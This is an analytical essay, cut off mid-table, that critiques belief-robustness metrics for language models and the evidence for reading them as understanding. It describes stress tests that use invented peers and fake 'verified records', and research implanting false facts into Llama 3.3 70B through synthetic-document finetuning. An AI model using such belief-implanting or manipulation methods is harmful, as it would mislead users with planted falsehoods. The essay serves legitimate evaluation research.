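# Checking belief-robustness metrics for language models against human judgements of understanding

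## What the metrics claim and what has not been tested

Belief-robustness metrics measure how firmly a language model keeps to a correct answer when the context of the question changes. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, processes text by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next fragment. Some of the metrics repeat a question after misleading material, some check whether the model's answers to related questions are consistent, and some use the model's internal activity. Researchers developed them because one correct answer is weak evidence that the model will give the same answer under less favourable conditions.

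Readers of these scores, and sometimes their designers, go further and treat a high score as a sign that the model understands the fact. Nobody appears to have tested whether people who looked at the model's answers would agree.

### The Belfast case

*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposed one of these metrics, Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB). It combines a model's accuracy on a target question with its accuracy on questions about related facts, called neighbour facts. One of the failures printed in the paper involves the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad, which ran from Belfast to Burnham Junction. The model was asked in which city in Waldo County, Maine, the line originated. It named Belfast in every sample, and the printed answer adds that Belfast is in Waldo County. But when asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, Maine, the model answered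 no.

The model may not have understood its own first answer, since a person who made both statements within a few minutes would seem to be reciting. Xu and colleagues offer a similar diagnosis, that the model wrongly believes Belfast lies outside the county. But the first answer states the opposite, so they are treating one of two conflicting outputs as the real belief, and nothing in the case settles which one should count. The model probably did not have the capital of Northern Ireland in mind, since it answered yes when asked whether Belfast is on the coast of Maine.

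Another problem is that the question contains the word Belfast twice, once in the railroad's name and once in its route. A model could therefore get a perfect record on this item by copying the answer from the prompt, without knowing anything about Maine.

The researchers then showed the model a passage that dismissed Belfast's location as a widely repeated claim and cited "verified records" placing Burnham Junction in the county. The model switched its answer to Burnham Junction. In this instance, a wrong answer about a neighbour fact did go together with fragility. However, the second version of the target question also no longer gave the route, so the passage may not fully explain the switch.

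Reasonable people could disagree about how much the model understands here, and their judgements would probably depend on how many of its answers they had read. Someone who read only the first answer would have no reason to doubt the model's understanding.

### Terms

A model samples its output from probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times and collecting the answers; Xu and colleagues drew 30 per target question. Self-consistency is the share of samples that give the same answer. According to *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), it began as a way to choose an answer by taking the most frequent one. Researchers now also use it to measure confidence.

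Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) point out in *Is This Your Final Answer?* that a model can get stuck on the same wrong answer, so high self-consistency does not make an answer true. A model can also abandon a correct answer that it has given consistently. In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues took 995 questions that one model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they showed the model a unanimous wrong answer from invented peers, its accuracy fell to 33.8%.

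A model's "belief" is a working label for a claim that the model asserts and uses across questions. The term implies nothing about inner experience. It is compatible with the caution in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) against picturing a model as a unified subject with stable beliefs, and with the paper's objection to treating next-word prediction as proof that a model has no access to meaning. Belief robustness is how far a model keeps a correct answer when the context is misleading, hostile or merely different. The label "belief" fits the claim about Belfast's location awkwardly, because the model asserted it in one place and contradicted it in another.

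The remaining terms come from psychological measurement theory. A construct is the property a researcher wants to measure, here understanding. Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers measure a proxy, which is something else that stands in for the construct. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different judges, give the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct.

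A measure can give consistent scores without agreeing with human judgement. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people and two small language models rated the same 300 responses. Each model rated every response three times and gave largely consistent ratings, but the models' scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.340 and 0.275, where 1 would be perfect linear agreement.

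Evidence for validity comes in several kinds. Content validity requires the questions to sample the whole construct. NCB's neighbour questions cover an entity's attributes, logical implications and thematic associations, but omit causal chains, which some philosophers regard as central to understanding. Convergent validity requires the score to rise and fall with other measures of the same construct, and ratings by human judges would be the obvious candidate. Discriminant validity requires that the score not merely track something else. NCB may be tracking how familiar or easy a fact is, because the high-scoring facts in its data also tend to be better known and easier. Predictive validity requires the score to forecast a later outcome, such as the result of a stress test, in which the researcher presents the model with misleading peers, sources or arguments and scores its answer again.

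### From a score to understanding

Someone who reads a high NCB score as a sign of understanding makes three inferences, usually without separating them. They infer from the score that the answer will hold up under pressure. They then take that stability as evidence that the model believes the claim, and the belief as evidence that the model understands it. Nearly all the published evidence concerns the first inference.

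That evidence is reasonably good. When Xu and colleagues ran stress tests on four models, facts with high NCB scores generally lost less accuracy than facts with low ones, even though the models had answered both groups almost perfectly beforehand. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate how probable the model takes a claim to be. To measure a claim's stability, they take the other claims that the model does not reject and calculate the share given which the claim's estimated probability stays above a threshold. For example, a model might treat "Oslo is in Norway" and "Paris is in France" as equally probable, but the Oslo claim could be less stable if the model also finds "Oslo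 is in Sweden" plausible.

To test whether this number was related to behaviour, they paired claims that had about the same probability but different stability, and challenged the model on each claim three times in conversation. The less stable claims moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject area. But the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for the difference was wholly above zero in 11 of the 36, wholly below it in one, and included zero in the rest. Shifts in either direction counted as movement, even if the model became more confident when challenged. I expect the association is real but modest.

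Wu and colleagues tested their metric, Cross-Contextual Consistency, against whether a model's answers were correct. The metric compares a model's answers to a plain question with its answers when an irrelevant sentence on the same topic comes first. On a set of arithmetic word problems, a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time, compared with 86% for self-consistency. The metric is therefore a useful signal of correctness, but a model can give a correct answer that it has merely memorised, so this result does not show that the metric measures understanding.

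The inference from stability to belief is much less well supported. An answer can survive pressure because the prompt contains it, or because the fact is so well known that no short passage changes the model's answer, and neither requires the model to use the claim across questions. Xu and colleagues address the matter largely by definition. They assume that a model is in one of two states with respect to a fact, define the structured state as one that yields coherent answers to neighbour questions, and interpret that state as robust belief. This is a legitimate way to define a term, but a stress test cannot then confirm that the definition picks out belief. That would take independent evidence, such as whether the model relies on the claim when it carries out an unrelated task.

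Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, object that when a dataset has ground-truth answers, a model's ability to solve the task can obscure its consistency. This objection applies to NCB. If a model placed Belfast in a neighbouring county and answered every related question accordingly, its answers would be consistent, but its score would still suffer because NCB rewards consistency only when the answers are also true.

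For at least some models, part of what looks like a belief also depends on how the question is asked. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares the probabilities that models stated with and without being told in the prompt which scoring rule would apply. For most of the models, the typical shift was roughly 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the size of the ordinary variation between samples. For a Llama model it was 0.22, more than twice that variation.

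No stress test or probe directly checks whether a model that believes a claim also understands it. Xu and colleagues describe the structured state as "a structured understanding of the target concept" and in the next sentence interpret it as robust belief, without discussing the inference from one to the other. Yet people can easily believe a claim without understanding it. A child can believe that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and defend the claim against doubters, without knowing why it is true.

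Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, observe that the relevant abilities usually occur together in people, so someone's failure to explain a thing is fair evidence that they do not understand it. They argue that the same inference is risky for a language model, because its output emerges from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. A poor mechanism can override a sound one on a particular question, and a correct answer can rest on mechanisms that nobody would want to call understanding. On this view, neither the earlier "Belfast" nor the "no" about Waldo County shows whether the model has the right geography.

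Their argument is about what understanding in a model ought to mean. Human judges may still reason about a model as they would about a person. Comparing NCB with the judges' ratings would therefore show whether the score tracks the understanding that people attribute to models, but even a close match would not show whether people were right to attribute it.

### The missing comparison with people

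Xu and colleagues write in their limitations section that NCB "lacks empirical validation against human judgments" of genuine understanding. They call it an operational proxy for belief robustness and deny that it directly measures human-like comprehension. Their experiments support this narrower claim, but not the broader one suggested by their earlier discussion of structured understanding. They leave human experiments to future work, along with studies of task performance, decision reliability and the detection of unusual or adversarial inputs.

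Three human experts reviewed each candidate neighbour question while the dataset was being built. They checked that it had a definite answer, a relevant connection to the entity and natural wording, and a question was kept only if at least two of them approved it. The researchers say this procedure ensures that NCB reflects "genuine, intersubjectively valid structural beliefs", which overstates what it can do. Expert review makes the questions more likely to be fair, but the experts did not rate any model's understanding.

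As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared NCB, or a similar metric, with human judgements of understanding, though a few come close. In *NormGym* (2026), 31 people checked an LLM judge, a language model used for rating, which had scored how accurately other models described the social norms in a simulated setting. In about 70% of their 300 ratings, they agreed or strongly agreed with the judge. But they saw the judge's score and reasons before giving their own view, which may have pulled them towards agreement, and they were asked about the accuracy of descriptions rather than about understanding.

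*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compares consistency with human judgement more directly, using older models and people's ratings of how plausible various events are. Among the variants of one model family, the one that agreed least with people was also by far the least consistent. This hints that consistency and agreement with people can be related, but the evidence comes from a handful of models, and people judged the events rather than any model's understanding. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) uses a model's score on comprehension questions as a proxy for its understanding of a program. The correct answers come from an earlier study with human subjects, but nobody asked those subjects, or anyone else, whether the model had understood the code.

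## How Neighbor-Consistency Belief is computed and tested

### The questions

To compute NCB, Xu and colleagues took 2,000 target questions from three existing collections (SimpleQA, HotpotQA and SciQ), with 500 each on the natural sciences, arts and culture, the social sciences, and sport. They used only facts that do not change over time, so that a model would not be marked wrong for an answer that used to be right. A language model made vague questions more specific. For example, "Who is the CEO?" would become a question about the CEO of a named company in 2015.

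DeepSeek-V3.2, another language model, then wrote the neighbour questions, starting from the correct answer to the target. Its instructions asked for nine per target, three of each type:

- Entity prerequisite questions ask about an attribute of the correct answer, such as its location or profession. They take a yes or a no.
- Logical implication questions ask about something that follows if the answer is correct, for example whether an event happened after a certain date. They also take a yes or a no.
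- Thematic association questions offer three options. The model has to pick the correct answer out from similar entities, using an attribute that the target question did not mention.

One model then checked the format of each question, and another tried to answer it without seeing the explanation behind the intended answer. The researchers discarded any question on which the second model's answer differed from the intended one, which tilted the dataset towards facts that language models already know. A third model checked the remaining questions against web searches, and three human experts voted on those that were left. On average, 7.84 neighbour questions per target passed all these checks. If the generator really produced nine each time, the checks removed only about one question in eight.

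The experts approved the questions, so their approval is the same whichever model answers. NCB is computed for each model on each fact, so two models can get very different scores on the same fact. The experts' approval therefore cannot confirm that the higher-scoring model understands the fact better.

The review was imperfect even as a check on the questions. In another failure printed in the paper, the model was consistently right that Queen Emma co-founded the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii with King Kamehameha IV, but it answered no to the neighbour question "Is Emma remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii?" Xu and colleagues conclude that the model knew the name but had failed to link it to the founding. However, "Emma" without the title is a common first name, and many people who know the history might also hesitate over the question.

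The neighbour questions may also have too many correct answers of yes. The printed failures include five neighbour questions whose correct answer is yes, and the model answered no to four of them. The paper gives no overall count of yes and no answers. If most correct answers are yes, a model that tends to agree would score well without knowing much, and one that tends to answer no would score badly on facts it knows.

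### The formula

The researchers put the target question to the model 30 times and each neighbour question 10 times, always in separate prompts and at a setting that lets the answers vary. They record the share of correct answers to each question and combine the shares:

$$S_{\text{NCB}} = p_0 \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_m)^{1/m}$$

Here $p_0$ is the share of correct answers to the target, and $p_1$ to $p_m$ are the shares for its $m$ neighbours. The second factor is the geometric mean of the neighbour shares. Without the root, each extra neighbour would tend to lower the score, so facts with nine neighbours would tend to look worse than facts with five.

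A geometric mean punishes a single bad value much more than an ordinary average does. Suppose a model always gets the target right, along with seven of its eight neighbours. The score then depends on the eighth:

| Share correct on the eighth neighbour | NCB | Ordinary average of the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 |

Zero is probably the least trustworthy value NCB can take. The fall from 0.75 to 0 comes from a single sample, when a model gets none of ten answers right instead of one. A model with a true 10% chance of answering correctly will miss all ten about 35% of the time, so the same model could score 0.75 on a fact in one run and 0 in the next. The published formula has no floor or smoothing to prevent this. A single flawed neighbour question can have the same effect, since a model that takes "Emma" to be someone unknown and answers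 no every time gets a zero for the whole fact.

Very different sets of answers can also produce the same score. A model that answers each of the eight neighbours correctly three times in four scores 0.75, about the same as a model that is always right on seven and almost always wrong on the eighth. Someone reading the answers might well see general shakiness in the first model and one isolated gap in the second, and rate their understanding differently.

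### The Bayesian argument

Xu and colleagues justify the formula with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They compare the structured state with an unstructured one, in which the model has only memorised isolated facts, and ask how much more probable the structured state becomes once the model has answered the target and all the neighbours correctly:

$$\frac{P(\text{structured} \mid \text{all correct})}{P(\text{unstructured} \mid \text{all correct})} = \frac{P(\text{all correct} \mid \text{structured})}{P(\text{all correct} \mid \text{unstructured})} \times \frac{P(\text{structured})}{P(\text{unstructured})}$$

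The first fraction on the right, the Bayes factor, measures how strongly the answers favour one state over the other. The second, the prior odds, compares how probable the two states were before anyone saw the answers.

The researchers simplify the Bayes factor by assuming that a model is equally likely to get the target right in either state, so the target cancels out. They also assume that in the structured state, the neighbour answers are independent of one another and each is almost certain to be correct. In the unstructured state, they assume the model does little better than guess on each neighbour, with a low chance of being correct. With a moderate number of neighbours, the probability of answering them all correctly is then close to 1 in the structured state and close to 0 in the unstructured state, so a full set of correct answers strongly favours the structured state.

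The guessing rate is the easiest of these assumptions to check. A guess is right half the time on a yes/no question and a third of the time on a three-way question. For a full set of six yes/no and three three-way questions, the chance of guessing all nine correctly is 1 in 1,728, which is small enough for the argument. But NCB takes the ninth root, so a model that gets the target right and guesses afresh on every neighbour would score about 0.44. A model that knows eight of the nine neighbours perfectly but always gets the ninth wrong would score 0, lower than the model that knows none of them.

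A more serious difficulty is the assumption that a model in the unstructured state has to guess at all. That state is defined as the memorisation of isolated facts, and a model could have memorised the neighbours as well. This seems quite likely for a famous entity, since its basic facts appear many times in training texts. Such memorisation would make correct answers much weaker evidence for the structured state. With eight neighbours and a 50% chance of getting each one right in the unstructured state, a full set of correct answers favours the structured state by 256 to 1. If memorisation raises that chance to 95%, the ratio is only about 1.5 to 1.

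The independence of the answers is doubtful for the same reason. Xu and colleagues ask each neighbour question in a separate prompt, which stops one answer from influencing the next but does not remove a common cause in the training data. A model trained on a lot of text about Newton will tend to get all the Newton questions right, whether or not it connects them.

Other steps hold up poorly too:

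- If both states are equally likely to produce a correct target answer, that answer carries no information about the state, and the derivation gives no reason to multiply by $p_0$. The researchers include it as an anchor.
- Nine correct neighbours are stronger evidence than five, but the root gives both sets a score of 1. The researchers call the score a monotonic proxy for the odds, and that can hold only between facts with the same number of neighbours.
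- The researchers never estimate the prior odds. If a model had one structured fact for every hundred unstructured ones, even a ratio of 256 to 1 would leave odds of only about 2.6 to 1.

The appendix nevertheless describes neighbour consistency as "mathematically equivalent to the posterior belief of the structured belief state". The argument is better read as a reason to ask about neighbours. An NCB of 0.9 does not mean there is a 90% probability that the model holds a structured belief, and only experiments can show whether the score is useful.

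### The stress tests

Xu and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen2.5, Qwen3, OLMo2 and Qwen3-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. These four models were released in 2024 and 2025 and are all far smaller than the strongest models of October 2026. For each model, the researchers kept only the facts that it had answered correctly in all 30 samples. This makes $p_0$ equal to 1 for every fact, so the tests compare facts by their neighbours alone. They ranked the facts by NCB and compared the top and bottom 5%, 20% and 35%.

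The pressure came from either peers or sources, with two versions of each test. In the peer tests, the prompt contained contributions from invented participants, who either gave a plausible wrong answer or only recited true facts about the wrong answer without addressing the question, for example facts about Leibniz when the correct answer was Newton. One source test attributed true but irrelevant statements about the wrong answer to a source, which ranged from a post on a conspiracy forum to a biography in the journal *Nature*. The other swapped the wrong entity into the neighbour facts and presented the result as "verified records".

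The table shows what share of its starting accuracy each 35% group lost when the prompt contained one interfering item and the model answered directly. Every group started at 99.4% or higher, so these shares are almost the same as the drops in percentage points.

| Model | Facts per group | Peers, high NCB | Peers, low NCB | Sources, high NCB | Sources, low NCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 233 | 16.0% | 25.7% | 12.8% | 20.5% |
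| Qwen3 | 250 | 17.6% | 28.8% | 14.6% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 161 | 11.3% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 22.1% |
| OLMo2 | 215 | 18.7% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 19.3% |

The gap between the groups is 10 or 11 points under peer pressure and 7 to 10 points under source pressure. The paper reports no confidence intervals for these results. A rough estimate that treats each fact as either kept or lost, which if anything overstates the noise, gives a standard error of about 4 points for the difference, so similar gaps in four models are unlikely to be chance. A single misleading item still cut accuracy on the high-NCB facts by between a ninth and a fifth.

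The gap also appeared at every size of Qwen2.5 tested, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), with no clear trend as size increased. Across all the models, group sizes and ways of answering, the high-NCB group lost less in 65 of the 66 comparisons in the main results. These comparisons overlap, because the 5% groups are contained in the 20% groups and those are contained in the 35% groups, so the count is weaker evidence than it sounds.

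The exception was OLMo2 under source pressure, when the model had a second turn to reconsider its answer. In the 5% groups, the drop was 5.5% for the low-NCB facts and 8.9% for the high-NCB facts. Each group has 31 facts, so the reversal amounts to about one fact and is weak evidence against NCB.

The results most favorable to NCB need the same caution, because the 5% groups contain only 27 to 36 facts, depending on the model. Under peer pressure, Qwen3 lost 51.0% in the lowest 5% and 12.3% in the highest, but for Qwen3-Thinking the figures were 17.0% and 13.1%. If NCB tracked fine differences in robustness, the lowest 5% should be more fragile than the lowest 35%. In Qwen3-Thinking they were less fragile (17.0% lost against 22.6%), and in Qwen2.5 the top 5% lost more than the top 35%. These groups are too small to settle whether NCB tracks such differences. The evidence supports a coarse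 division into more and less robust facts, and probably not much more.

How a model is prompted to answer can affect a fact's robustness as much as its NCB does, and a fixed NCB score cannot capture that effect. Under source pressure, asking Qwen3 to reason step by step before answering raised the loss for its high-NCB facts from 14.6% to 33.9%, which is more than its low-NCB facts lost when it answered directly. A second turn for reflection usually helped, and cut the loss for Qwen3's low-NCB facts under peer pressure from 28.8% to 16.0%.

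### Problems with the comparison

One version of the source test overlaps with the score it is meant to check. Its prompt lists the true neighbour facts as "widely repeated claims", then contradicts them by attaching the same descriptions to the wrong entity. Only a model that has learned the neighbour facts can recognise the "verified records" as false this way. In the Belfast case, the misleading passage contradicted the same neighbour fact that the model had got wrong. This test would therefore produce some link between NCB and resistance by design, but that cannot explain the whole result, because the peers in the other tests never contradict a neighbour fact and the gap there is at least as large.

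Another problem is that in all three printed failures, including Belfast, the target question in the stress test is worded differently from the one that produced the original answer, and usually contains fewer clues. In the hospital example, the researchers first asked which queen was King Kamehameha IV's co-founder. In the stress test, they described him only as "the fourth monarch of Hawaii" and asked "what Queen?" The model answered Queen Victoria, after a single peer had confirmed that Victoria reigned over the United Kingdom. If the researchers reworded questions like this throughout, some of the lost accuracy comes from the rewording. To measure how much, they would need to ask the reworded questions without the misleading material, and they report no such test.

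How refusals are counted also affects the results. Xu and colleagues calculate accuracy only over responses that contain an answer, and report the share of such responses separately as coverage. If a model declines to answer 20 times out of 30 and gets 9 of the other 10 right, its accuracy on that fact is 90%, although it answered correctly in only 30% of its attempts. If it declines all 30 times, its accuracy is 0. This matters most for Qwen3-Thinking, which declined more often on low-NCB facts. Its accuracy on those facts may be higher than if it had been forced to answer, in which case the table understates the gap. Human judges could also disagree about whether declining under pressure counts as losing a belief or as sensible caution.

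In the pilot study, unanimous wrong peers cut Qwen3's accuracy to 33.8%. One of the later experiments appears to test the same situation with the same model, but the drop was much smaller. As the number of wrong peers among six rose from none to all, accuracy fell from 97% to 62% on low-NCB facts and from 98% to 81% on high-NCB facts. Leaving out the facts in the middle of the ranking does not explain the difference, because if the low and high groups each contain 35% of the facts, average accuracy would be about 50% even if the model had missed every fact in between.

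The paper doesn't explain the difference. The pilot may have used different questions, since it had 995 facts (955 according to a figure in the paper), whereas the group sizes in the main tests imply a pool of only about 720 for the same model. The prompts may also have differed. The peer-pressure template Xu and colleagues printed includes an instruction for the model to give its own best answer "based on your training", which could well encourage it to resist. The amount of accuracy lost seems to depend heavily on the set-up, so the 33.8% figure is not a reliable guide to the typical effect of peer pressure. The ordering of high- and low-NCB facts is more dependable.

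Qwen3's accuracy was also much higher when one of the six peers gave the correct answer. The researchers compare this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people resisted a mistaken majority more easily when one other person disagreed with it. For a language model, a simpler possible explanation is that the dissenting peer puts the correct answer into the prompt, so the model only has to choose it. That peer's position in the list made almost no difference.

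### Familiarity

Xu and colleagues checked whether their results depend on how many neighbours they use and how they weight them. When they recomputed NCB with random subsets of the neighbours, the high-NCB group stayed ahead even with only 20% of them (about two per target). It also stayed ahead when they doubled the weight of any one type of neighbour question. They take these results as a sign that robust belief is a "holistic structural property".

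These checks suggest that the ranking doesn't depend on a few lucky questions, but they are weaker evidence that the score measures the structure of beliefs. If two random questions about an entity do nearly as well as eight, and it makes no difference whether logical implications or loose associations count for more, then the score may reflect something general that affects every question about the entity. That could be structured belief or simply how well known the entity is.

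The researchers' own data point towards the second. They had DeepSeek-V3 rate each fact from 1 to 10 for popularity and for difficulty. The high-NCB facts had a median popularity of about 7 and the low-NCB facts about 4, and the low-NCB facts were also rated harder. The researchers report no human check of these ratings. The model's popularity ratings may partly reflect how often a topic appeared in its training data, though that might be the more relevant quantity for this purpose.

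NCB could predict robustness because familiarity with a fact raises both, even without any structure among the model's beliefs. If a fact concerns a famous person, the training texts will have repeated that person's dates, profession and nationality along with it, so the model gets the neighbours right and NCB is high. They will also have repeated the target fact in many different contexts, so one misleading passage has less effect on the answer. For an obscure railroad in Maine, the model may have seen the target fact only a handful of times and some of the neighbours never.

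Familiarity could account for the whole gap, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model keeps its correct answers under pressure on 85% of familiar facts and 65% of obscure ones, and that NCB makes no difference among equally familiar facts. If three-quarters of the facts in the high-NCB group are familiar, but only a quarter of those in the low-NCB group, the model will keep its answers on 80% of the first group and 70% of the second. That 10-point difference is about the same as the one measured under peer pressure in the stress tests. The real proportions are unknown, so familiarity may not be the explanation, but the published results do not rule it out.

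Xu and colleagues explain the same pattern differently, arguing that low-NCB facts are fragile because the model has tried to memorise obscure material without a structured understanding of it. They also warn that relying on NCB could marginalise specialised knowledge, which models often treat as unstructured because it is obscure. They may be right, and both explanations could hold, since a model that has read more about a subject may also have learned how its parts fit together. The paper neither compares equally familiar facts that differ in NCB nor adjusts statistically for familiarity, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

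## Other measures of how firmly a model holds a belief

Xu and colleagues tested facts that the models had already learned, so they couldn't control how much training text covered each fact. Other researchers put a new claim into a model and see how widely the model applies it and how well the claim holds up. Others have tested facts or opinions that a model already has, under pressure ranging from one harmless sentence to a 20-turn argument. These measures rest on different assumptions about what a belief is, and their designers checked them against different things.

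### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a model released by Meta, one fact at a time. They wanted to know whether the model would merely repeat a new claim or treat it like something it had learned in its original training. They call this belief depth, and they define it by three properties:

- Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. One implanted claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
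- Robustness is whether the model keeps the claim under challenge. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.
- Internal representation is whether the model's internal activity treats the claim like a true statement. The researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and then applied them to the implanted claim.

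Nine of the facts were egregiously false, such as the claim that New Zealand has a third main island. Five were subtler technical falsehoods, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The other ten concerned recent events, half of which happened after the model's training data ended.

For each claim, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, and implanted the claim in three ways. In prompting, they placed the claim in the instructions that precede a conversation, and kept the most effective of 20 versions. In model editing, they altered a small part of the model's parameters to swap one association for another, such as 350°F for 450°F. In synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model further on 40,000 ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 generated documents that supported the claim, including news articles, textbook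 passages and academic papers.

Model editing mostly failed, even on generality. Prompted models used the claim in other tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Only the document-trained models usually did this and also kept the claim when challenged, though they were weaker on the egregious facts. One implanted claim was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when they had rejected it. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model then gave the real result, but the document-trained model repeated the false one, citing "verified information".

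In a test with a different model and six of the facts, reasoning for longer before answering also made almost no difference to how often the model gave the false answer.

The probes classified most prompted claims as true, along with the document-trained ones, even though the prompted models readily stopped asserting their claims when challenged. A probe classifying a claim as true is therefore weak evidence that the claim will survive a challenge.

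The researchers also ran a stricter test on a smaller model, training probes to separate implanted false facts from true ones. These probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all five events from after the training data ended and three of the five from before. Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference does not prove that the model disbelieves the implanted facts. Their synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and a probe could be detecting traces of that wording.

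### Why training on documents worked

To find out what made the training effective, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how varied they were. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. Variety made little difference when they asked the model about the claim directly, but models trained on more varied documents did much better on the generality tests. The researchers conclude that variety forces the model to integrate the claim with its existing knowledge. A simpler possibility is that varied documents happen to cover more of the situations in the tests.

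It also mattered that the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim plainly. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions named in them made almost no difference. Even a warning at the top of every document that its contents were false had little effect, except on the egregious facts. The researchers prevented the belief from forming only when they trained the model on conversations in which it was told to pretend the claim was true. Without those instructions, the model went back to stating the truth.

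The claim's plausibility before training also mattered. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted the training's success fairly well, with an r² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.6 on most of the tests.

These findings bear on the familiarity problem with NCB, because Xu and colleagues could only observe that well-known facts tend to be robust, whereas Slocum and colleagues created the familiarity themselves. In their experiments, 500 documents were too few to implant most claims. The effect typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the model then defended the false claim and applied it elsewhere. Training on many documents about a subject can therefore produce both robustness and coherent answers to related questions. But the variety of the documents had a separate effect, so a popularity rating like the one Xu and colleagues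 collected would capture only part of what matters.

The generality scores have a confound too. Models trained only on the synthetic documents brought up the implanted subject where it was barely relevant. In one example, a model giving advice about a career in health policy brought up a drug for ALS, a neurological disease, because the implanted claim was about that drug's approval. The ordinary web pages in the final training data and a marker at the start of each synthetic document reduced this tendency but did not remove it, so the scores may partly reflect the tendency rather than broad application of the belief.

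### The inverse-cube law of gravity

One of the egregious implanted claims was that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, under which doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force between them to an eighth, rather than the actual quarter.

The document-trained model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and its implanted beliefs about gravity affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated the law, it could identify the claim as false. They mention this contrast in one sentence, and the robustness transcripts they print are about the Kansas vote, so it is hard to know how consistently the model did both.

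Like the Belfast case, this leaves two conflicting outputs and no obvious way to decide which one is the model's belief. The critique prompt also implies that something in the text is false, so the model may only need to pick out the least plausible claim. The model's earlier training also included a great deal of correct physics, which could affect the critique without affecting the calculations. There is no particular reason to think the model is applying a formula it was taught but privately doubts, as a person who behaved this way might be.

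An average over the two tasks would have hidden the conflict. Slocum and colleagues report each test separately, which is an advantage over a single score like NCB.

### What belief depth was checked against

Robustness also depended heavily on the kind of challenge. The document-trained models mostly withstood argument, but their belief in the false claim fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed, true account. The original model changed its answers to a comparable degree for most types of fact when the search returned the false account, so this weakness was not specific to implanted beliefs.

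Slocum and colleagues knew exactly which claims they had implanted, so they could compare each trained model with the original model and with the results of the other methods. For the internal tests, they could also compare the implanted claims with known truths. This evidence is stronger than any available for NCB, because the researchers changed the model themselves and then measured the effect. However, it only shows whether implanted claims behave like ordinary knowledge, not whether either amounts to belief in a richer sense or to understanding.

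An LLM judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, decided whether each answer fitted the true or the false version, and the researchers excluded answers it found ambiguous. The judge's instructions differed between tests. For questions about a consequence of the claim, an answer that never mentioned the false version usually counted as fitting the true one. For rough numerical estimates, such an answer counted as ambiguous unless it explicitly used the true facts. A model could therefore get a higher belief rate on the estimates than on the consequences even if it behaved the same way on both. The paper reports no human ratings of the answers.

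### Adding irrelevant context

Wu and colleagues apply almost no pressure. They define Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3) by how little a model's answers change when an irrelevant sentence comes first:

$$\text{C3}(x;\mathcal{E}) = 1 - \widetilde{D}\big(P(Y \mid x),\, P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $P(Y \mid x)$ is the distribution of the model's answers to it. $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of sentences that are added before the question one at a time, and $P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)$ is the average of the resulting answer distributions. $\widetilde{D}$ is a distance between $P(Y \mid x)$ and $P^{\mathcal{E}}(Y \mid x)$, scaled from 0 to 1.

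Each added sentence has to stay on topic, avoid hinting at the answer and do more than restate the question. For example, a question about which EP a singer released in 2019 might follow a remark that artists can release an EP in any year. The researchers collected 30 answers with the added context and 30 without it. They mainly compared the two sets using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, which is based on how similar answers are within each set and across the two sets, so it works for free-form text as well as multiple choice.

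C3 is easier to illustrate with a simpler distance, the change in how often a model picks the first of two answers. If the model picks that answer in 27 of 30 plain trials but only 21 of 30 trials with added context, the share drops from 90% to 70%, so the distance is 0.2 and C3 is 0.8.

The C3 formula does not use the correct answer, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a perfect score, whereas NCB would give it zero. The formula also doesn't require the model to favour any answer. If a model splits evenly between two answers both with and without the extra sentence, its distribution has not changed, so its C3 is 1, while its self-consistency would be only 0.5. C3 therefore measures firmness only as insensitivity to irrelevant context, which is necessary for holding a belief but not sufficient.

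Wu and colleagues checked the metric against whether answers were correct, using 16 models and six benchmarks. Their main statistic was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An uninformative score would get 0.5 and a perfect one would get 1. The table gives the averages over the 16 models.

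| Benchmark | C3 | Self-consistency |
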